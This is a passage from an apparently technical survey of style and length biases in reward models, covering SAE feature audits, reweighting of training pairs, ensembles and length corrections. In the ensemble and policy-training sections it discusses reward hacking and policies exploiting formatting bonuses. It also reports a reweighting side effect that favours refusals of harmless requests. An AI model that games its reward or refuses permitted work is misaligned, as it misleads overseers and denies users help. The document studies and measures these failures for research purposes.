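Verhoeven and colleagues then described each response with 84 features, including dialogue acts, politeness, emotion and complexity (which covers length), and used a regression to relate them to these probabilities. Most of the features had more influence on held-out pairs than on training pairs. This was clearest for length. The reward models were usually right about unseen pairs when the preferred answer was longer or more complex, but they had to memorise pairs in which it was shorter. They also generalised to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request, but had to memorise those in which it was a refusal.

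In PRISM, whose responses come from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each response. The reward models are not given the language models' names, so they must be responding to how those models write. This could be one source of the preferences Fein and colleagues found for particular models' writing.

The results for formatting are less clear. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained a small SAE on the differences between preferred and rejected answers. In COMMUNITY, formatting features appeared both in pairs that the reward models got right without training and in pairs that they didn't, so formatting doesn't separate general rules from memorised exceptions.

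A general rule such as "longer is better" should recur in reward models trained on other data with the same imbalance, unlike memorised exceptions. However, the reward models in the study all come from the Llama family, so it can't show whether the base model contributed to the rule. Verhoeven and colleagues also caution that their results are associations, not causal estimates.

### Retraining on reweighted pairs

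In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affects a reward model's style bias, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the base model and trained on 74,508 of Skywork's v0.2 preference pairs.

The estimates rely on a quantity called susceptibility. Wang and colleagues took the trained reward model and repeatedly nudged its weights with gradient steps and random noise, which gave 400 slightly different versions of it. For each version, they measured the loss on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a split to a training pair z is

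χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the loss on the split, ℓ the loss on pair z, and L the average loss over all training pairs. Suppose that in three versions, ℓ − L is −0.1, 0 and 0.1, while the Hard loss is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The versions that fit this pair best do worst on Hard comparisons. The covariance is −0.0067 and χ is 0.0067, so giving the pair more weight should raise the Hard loss.

Wang and colleagues used these three numbers for every pair to solve for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. They wanted a higher Easy loss because style helps the model there. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

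They compared the result with a simpler scheme that gives pairs less weight when the preferred answer is longer and more weight when it is shorter. The table shows one training run for each.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy–Hard gap | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 74.0 |
| Susceptibility weights | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 19.7 | 72.5 |
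| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −25.7 | 64.6 |

The susceptibility weights more than halve the gap. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar results. On average, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The length-only weights overcorrect, making the model much less accurate when the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one.

Wang and colleagues made the length-only weights depend on length far more steeply than the susceptibility weights do, so the overshoot doesn't show that length-only weighting is a poor method. They acknowledge that a gentler version might work better. If the effects scaled in proportion, a version about 40 percent as strong would match the susceptibility weights' 12.2-point gain on Hard. Scores would fall by about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for the susceptibility weights,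 which would then have a modest advantage.

The three runs used the same base model and the same pairs, yet reliance on style ranged from strong to reversed. This is good evidence that preference data largely determine the weight a reward model gives to style, at least for length. The evidence is weaker for Markdown, because the susceptibility weights have small negative correlations with differences in lists and headings, and these correlations almost disappear among pairs of similar length.

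The susceptibility weights had a side effect on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the correct response is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Average Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 pairs, 2.8 percent of the data, in which the rejected response is a refusal and the preferred one is at least twice as long. Penalizing length in these pairs also penalizes answering the question. Resetting the weights of these pairs to 1 brought accuracy back to 83.0 percent, with no loss on the Hard split overall.

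Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both as the target for the weights and to test the result, so the improvement may be smaller on other measures of style bias. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it is not a fully independent check either.

### Using the same data with other base models

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models from three other base models, using the weights they had computed on Gemma-2-9B. All four started from instruction-tuned versions. The figures are averages over five runs.

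| Base model | Gap, original weights | Gap, Gemma-2-9B's weights | Change in Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.3 | 10.5 | +16.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.2 | 17.0 | +14.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.4 | 13.8 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6 | 34.8 | +2.8 |

With the original weights, the gaps range only from 39.6 to 45.2 points. The six Llama reward models in Sun and colleagues' experiments share a base model but were trained on different preference data, and their gaps range more widely, from 30.2 to 58.0 points. We would expect this pattern if the data determined how much a model relies on style.

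Skywork's second series of reward models, trained on a much larger curated dataset, mostly fits too. According to its developers' figures, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, the gap is 35.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 33.5 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 24.2 for Qwen3-4B and 23.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. At 8 billion parameters, it is 21.8 for Qwen3 but 10.5 for Llama-3.1. The same figures give a gap of only 21.2 for Skywork's v0.2 model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't fit at all. That model's Easy accuracy is lower than its Normal accuracy, which is odd enough to suggest an error.

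The reweighting results suggest that how a model acquires style bias depends on the base model. Training-pair weights computed on Gemma work well across a more than tenfold range of Gemma sizes but reduce Llama's gap by only 4.8 points. Llama may learn a similar style bias from different pairs. But Wang and colleagues didn't compute susceptibilities for Llama, so the method may work less well there even with Llama's own pair weights. Either way, a correction to the training data doesn't necessarily work in another model family, even when both models start with a similar bias.

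### What carries over from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of inheritance, though for values instead of style. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with the same data and settings. They then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships.

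This difference was largest at the first checkpoint, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs with varying amounts of data, the Llama and Gemma models became close after about 100,000 pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both. The same difference appears in the next-word probabilities of the original language models, before any reward training, so it must have begun there.

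The language models also differ in how readily they use Markdown. Christian and colleagues compared the probability that Gemma (p) and Llama (q) give each possible first token of the answer, using

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Gemma is much more likely than Llama to open its answer with bold text. The double asterisk, which starts bold text in Markdown, had the lowest score of about 85,500 tokens, at −0.51, followed by "Love" at −0.39. For comparison, a token with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 would score −0.48.

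This describes what the two models write, and a reward model based on Gemma does not necessarily reward bold text more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gaps for Gemma were only 4 to 6 points larger than for Llama, and they combine the effects of Markdown and length. Christian and colleagues have released their training checkpoints, so researchers could measure the bonus for bold text directly during training. If the preference is inherited, the Gemma and Llama models would differ most at the start and converge later, as they do for values.

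### Formatting features in trained policies

When Zhang and colleagues trained policies against their injected reward models, the policies used bold text and lists more often. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single fixed batch.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the corresponding changes inside a policy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems, using a simple rule instead of a reward model. The rule rewarded correct answers that appeared inside a required wrapper. They then trained one SAE on hidden states from the original model and all its checkpoints, so each feature has the same direction in all of them.

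The features that grew in step with the reward (correlations of 0.84 to 0.93) mostly respond to paragraph breaks, newlines, Markdown and the starts of reasoning steps. Any steadily growing feature would correlate with a rising reward, so an intervention gives better evidence. When the directions of the features that had grown most were added to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the wrapper rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 33.3 percent.

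The reward depended on the wrapper, so growth in formatting features is unsurprising and doesn't show that reward models encode style in the same way. The changes were also largest near the output, with a maximum at layer 27 of 28 more than four times that at layer 6. Late layers serve a different purpose in a policy, which generates the formatting, than in a reward model, which only scores it.

The method would suit reward models well. An SAE trained jointly on a base model and successive reward-model checkpoints could show whether preference training creates new formatting features, strengthens existing ones, or changes only how later layers use them.

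## What shared encodings would mean for auditing and correcting reward models

If reward models built on the same base model share style features, researchers could search for those features once and catalogue them. An entry might give the feature's layer and number, some texts that activate it, and how much the score changed when researchers removed it from each reward model tested. Anyone checking a new reward model from the same base could start with the catalogue.

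A catalogue of shared features would save little computing time, because Sun and colleagues' search takes only minutes. It would save some of the work of checking what a feature responds to and what else changes when it is removed, which is most of the effort. It would also let researchers compare models on the same features. Reusable corrections are harder to justify, because an edit that reduces the style bonus in one model can damage general accuracy in another, as an edit based on Skywork's features did in Tulu.

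### An audit of a new Llama-based reward model

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a new reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The auditor can reuse the two sets of answer pairs from the single-layer test described earlier, one varying only the formatting and the other only the correctness. The auditor also needs a third set, in which each prompt asks for a table, a list or a code block and only one of the two answers supplies it.

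Sun and colleagues describe how to make the formatting pairs. The auditor scores all three sets, then runs the formatting pairs through the model with the Llama Scope SAEs and records how active each catalogued feature is. If features that normally respond to Markdown stay inactive, fine-tuning has probably changed the hidden states too much for the catalogue to apply. If they respond, the auditor ablates them and scores all three sets again. As a control, the auditor also does a run with SAE reconstruction only.

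The table gives invented results, as average score gaps within each kind of pair.

| Pairs | Original model | Reconstruction only | Catalogued features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown vs plain text | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct vs incorrect | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Requested format vs plain text | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The catalogued features account for 1.1 of the 1.9 points that remain after reconstruction, or 58 percent of the Markdown bonus. The rest comes from outside the catalogue. The correctness gap barely changes, but an average can stay the same while many individual preferences flip, so the auditor should also check Normal accuracy on RM-Bench.

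The last row is a reason not to use this edit as a general correction. A feature that detects asterisks responds the same way whether or not the user asked for bold text, so ablating it also removes most of the reward for following a formatting request. The auditor could switch the edit off for prompts that request formatting, but would need a reliable way to recognise them. RM-Bench wouldn't reveal the problem, because its style comparisons treat formatting as irrelevant to correctness.

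A borrowed feature catalogue can lead an auditor to miss a format bias or to see one that the scores don't support. A model may have learned formatting features of its own, or use features beyond layer 9, where the catalogue has no entries. Ablating the catalogued features would then change little, and an auditor who skipped the scoring test might conclude that the model has no format bias. The catalogued features may also be very active in a model that gives them almost no weight, and an auditor who looked only at activation might then report a bias that doesn't appear in the scores.

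### Shared features and ensembles

If several reward models share a feature and reward it in the same way, they also share a weakness. This matters for ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models so that a policy can't exploit one model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) reports that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answers.

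Suppose that three reward models add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for bold text. Their average adds 1.0, the same as a typical member. Taking the lowest of the three scores instead still leaves a bonus of at least 0.8. For errors that vary from answer to answer, let each of n models have error variance σ², with correlation ρ between any two models. The variance of the average is

σ² (1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ)

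With five models, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ².

Using different base models doesn't guarantee independent errors. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come from three families, but all prefer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style. When a question lists several possible answers in a sentence, the four newer models favour the first, while the older DeBERTa model favours the last. On GSM8K, the newer models' accuracy differs by 4.4 to 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer comes first or last. An ensemble of those four would keep this position bias. Adding DeBERTa would offset some of it, but DeBERTa is a much weaker model.

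An ensemble probably needs variety in both base models and preference data. Mixing base models should help with the inherited value biases that Christian and colleagues found, but it would probably leave most of the style bias, because reliance on style seems to depend more on the preference data. No published study appears to have compared ensembles whose members share style features with ensembles whose members don't.

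### Searching for biases without looking inside

Paired responses can reveal only the biases that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for others. A language model proposes biases in plain English, tests whether the reward model favours answers with each property, and refines the most promising ideas over several rounds. This evolutionary search did better than generating many proposals at once and keeping the best.

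The search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A catalogue of Markdown features might never have prompted a test for extra spaces. The researchers also trained known biases into reward models to check whether the search would find them. A feature catalogue needs the same kind of check. The reward models that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained to prefer bold text or lists would be suitable, but they use Llama-3, so the check would need SAEs for that version.

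*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for RM-Mistral-7B's existing preferences in 50 pairs of answers, then tested those explanations on altered versions of the answers. This left six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these candidates improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy.

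*BiasScope* (2026) runs a similar loop on language models that act as judges, but it also uses the judges' explanations of their own mistakes, which a reward model that returns only a number can't provide.

External searches and internal audits would work well together, because a search can find a bias without identifying its cause, and an audit can test a cause if the researcher knows what to look for. After finding the preference for extra spaces, a researcher could make pairs that differ only in spacing, search for the responsible features, and ablate them in other models with the same base. Scoring the same pairs with Skywork's Llama-based and Qwen-based models would also show whether the preference follows the training pipeline or the base model.

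### Building the reward from SAE features

Another option is to design the reward model so that its score is a sum of SAE features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They first train an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3, using only the last token of each sentence. They then discard all the layers above it, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the remaining layers and a linear head on Skywork's preference pairs. The score is

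r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, the settings imply 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. Everything that affects the score has to pass through one of them, whereas an ordinary reward model can use directions that the SAE misses.

This doesn't hurt accuracy, at least on RewardBench 2. A 4.3-billion-parameter version, made from the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's v0.2 model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The comparison didn't include Skywork's newer V2 models.

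The weights are easy to change. Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts and left most other scores alone. The same method could reduce a bonus for lists or bold text if the relevant features respond only to style. A feature's label may not show whether it does. GPT-4o labelled feature 58353, which has a positive weight, as "Calculations and programming". But two of its three example texts end with a boxed final answer, a common format in maths solutions, so the feature may partly reward the format.

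SARM could make shared encodings easier to study. If researchers trained two SARMs with the same SAE on different preference data, they could compare the weights feature by feature. But training also changes the layers below the encoder, so a feature may respond to different text in the two models. Freezing those layers would prevent this but might lower accuracy.

### Corrections that don't depend on shared features

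A reusable set of features is worth having only if it works better than simpler corrections. The table compares the main options.

| Correction | Access needed | Cost | Main side effect found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Scores and text | One constant to choose | Policies may write too little |
| Locally weighted regression | Scores and lengths for many answers | A regression | Can reverse the style preference |
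| Final-layer projection | Last hidden state | A set of contrasting answers | May remove useful information |
| SAE ablation | Hidden states and a matching SAE | 10–15 percent more computation | Lower Easy accuracy, and sometimes general damage |
| Replacing neurons with medians | Activations in many layers | 500 examples and 100 search trials | Lower accuracy when the better answer has fewer paragraphs |
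| Reweighting training pairs | Weights and training data | Estimating each pair's influence, then retraining | Can favour refusals of harmless requests |
| Counterfactual pairs | Weights and new training data | Hundreds of thousands of rewritten answers, then retraining | Accuracy stayed near chance in small models |

Locally weighted regression treats the score as a debiased reward plus a term that depends only on length:

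r = r* + b(length)

The correction estimates b by comparing answers of similar length, then subtracts b from the reward. This assumes quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers in the sample really are better, the correction also removes part of the reward they deserve.

When Shinoda and colleagues applied the correction to FsfairX, it reversed the model's style preference on RM-Bench. Overall accuracy hardly changed (71.33 to 71.28 percent), so the reversal isn't visible in the average. On RewardBench, the same correction raised overall accuracy from 86.68 to 90.08 percent. One explanation is that RM-Bench's detailed answers are often several times longer than its concise ones, so any error in b matters much more.

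Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) retrained the reward model instead in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer won and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. Some variants kept an answer's meaning but changed its length, while others kept its length but made the content worse. If a long answer A beat B but usually lost when shortened to B's length, they added a training pair in which B beat the shortened A. By this test, length had decided 47 percent of the pairs.

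The new labels come from another reward model's judgments of the edited answers, so retraining can pass on that model's mistakes about content. Kim and colleagues tested the retrained model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent, about the same as guessing. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy was 48.6 percent before retraining and 50.6 percent after. The retrained model no longer chooses the longer answer by default, but these results are little evidence that it recognises the better one. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, left accuracy on the short-answer pairs at 24.8 percent.

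### Choosing one answer from many

Fein and colleagues tested length corrections in best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers to each prompt. They fitted new length directions on 293 AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest answers to each, and tested them on 512 others. Removing these directions lowered the mean absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. With Huang and colleagues' length calibration, the regression method described above, the correlation was 0.12.

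| Correlation of score with length, within prompts | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Projection | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Length calibration | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |

The calibration does work when all the prompts are pooled, lowering the mean absolute correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 2. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four scores rises by about 0.24 per 100 words. Subtracting that line lowers the longer answer to each prompt by about 0.24 relative to the shorter one.

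The projection also improved the selected answers in four of the five models. Adjusted for length, their win rates against the uncorrected model's choices were between 51.5 and 54.4 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B's was 46.2 percent, significantly below 50. This model had the smallest correlation before the projection, so it had little to gain, and the projection may have removed something useful.

Projecting out the length direction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. For current reward models, removing the direction made selection less dependent on length but no more accurate on maths.

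### Training a policy on corrected scores

Shinoda and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train language models on pairs of best and worst answers chosen by their corrected reward models. DPO adjusts the language model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The table gives AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length |
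|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 |
| GRM | Neuron medians | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 |
| GRM | Length regression | 39.77 | 47.59 | 2,119 |
| FsfairX | None | 37.78 | 49.74 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX | Neuron medians | 39.49 | 51.19 | 2,345 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 44.03 | 46.88 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 43.11 | 47.07 | 1,929 |

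The length penalty gives the best length-controlled win rates but lowers the ordinary ones, and the same happens with Gemma-2-9B. Which result matters more depends on whether the extra length is useful to readers. The neuron edit improves both rates for Llama. With Gemma and GRM, however, the ordinary win rate fell from 57.24 to 56.62 percent, and the score on MT-Bench, another test of answer quality, fell from 8.01 to 7.89, so Shinoda and colleagues' claim that the edit avoids trade-offs is too strong.

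It is also unclear why the edit would help with FsfairX, since it hardly changed how often that model preferred answers with more of each style feature. The gains of one or two points could be variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several random seeds would help show whether they are.

Kim and colleagues report a larger effect with reinforcement learning. Using their retrained reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 18.97 to 37.18 percent and its ordinary win rate from 28.45 to 32.55 percent, while its answers became 45 percent shorter. These gains are surprising, given that the reward model's benchmark accuracy is near chance. Brevity alone doesn't explain them, because a policy trained with another length correction wrote slightly shorter answers and won only 11.34 percent of comparisons. The retrained model may score the answers of the policy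 it trained more accurately than it scores benchmark answers.

Correcting one bias can also encourage another. After DPO with GRM's uncorrected scores, Gemma averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer on MT-Bench. It averaged 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with length regression. The increase didn't occur with FsfairX, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Lamparth and colleagues explain how this can happen. When training balances reward against distance from the starting policy, the best policy is

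π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose that the starting policy is equally likely to give a long hedged answer, a short confident one or a short hedged one, with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. If β is 1, the trained policy gives the confident answer 35 percent of the time. Subtracting 1 point from the long answer raises that share to 55 percent, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

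In their experiment, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels when the reward had no length penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, through best-of-N sampling or training, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

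This limits what RM-Bench results can show about SAE ablation. If a reward model's main Markdown features are ablated, a policy trained against it might use capital letters, HTML tags or very short paragraphs to get the same bonus for visible structure. DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy little opportunity to discover such alternatives. A better test would let the policy generate new answers throughout training, then compare its use of every kind of formatting with and without the ablation.

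### Closed models

Most internal methods need the reward model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. If the developer provides scores, outsiders can still run paired tests, search automatically for biases, and apply length corrections. A catalogue of features from an open base model could suggest which pairs to test first, especially if the closed reward model has the same base, but it couldn't show which features the closed model uses.

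Developers can do the work that requires a model's weights, as OpenAI did when it trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model. Without receiving the weights, an outside auditor could supply the answer pairs and ask the developer for the score gaps before and after ablation, with random features as a control. If the developer doesn't share scores either, the auditor has only the finished policy. Its use of bold text and lists may come from pretraining, example answers or the reward model, and the auditor can't distinguish these causes using only the policy's outputs.
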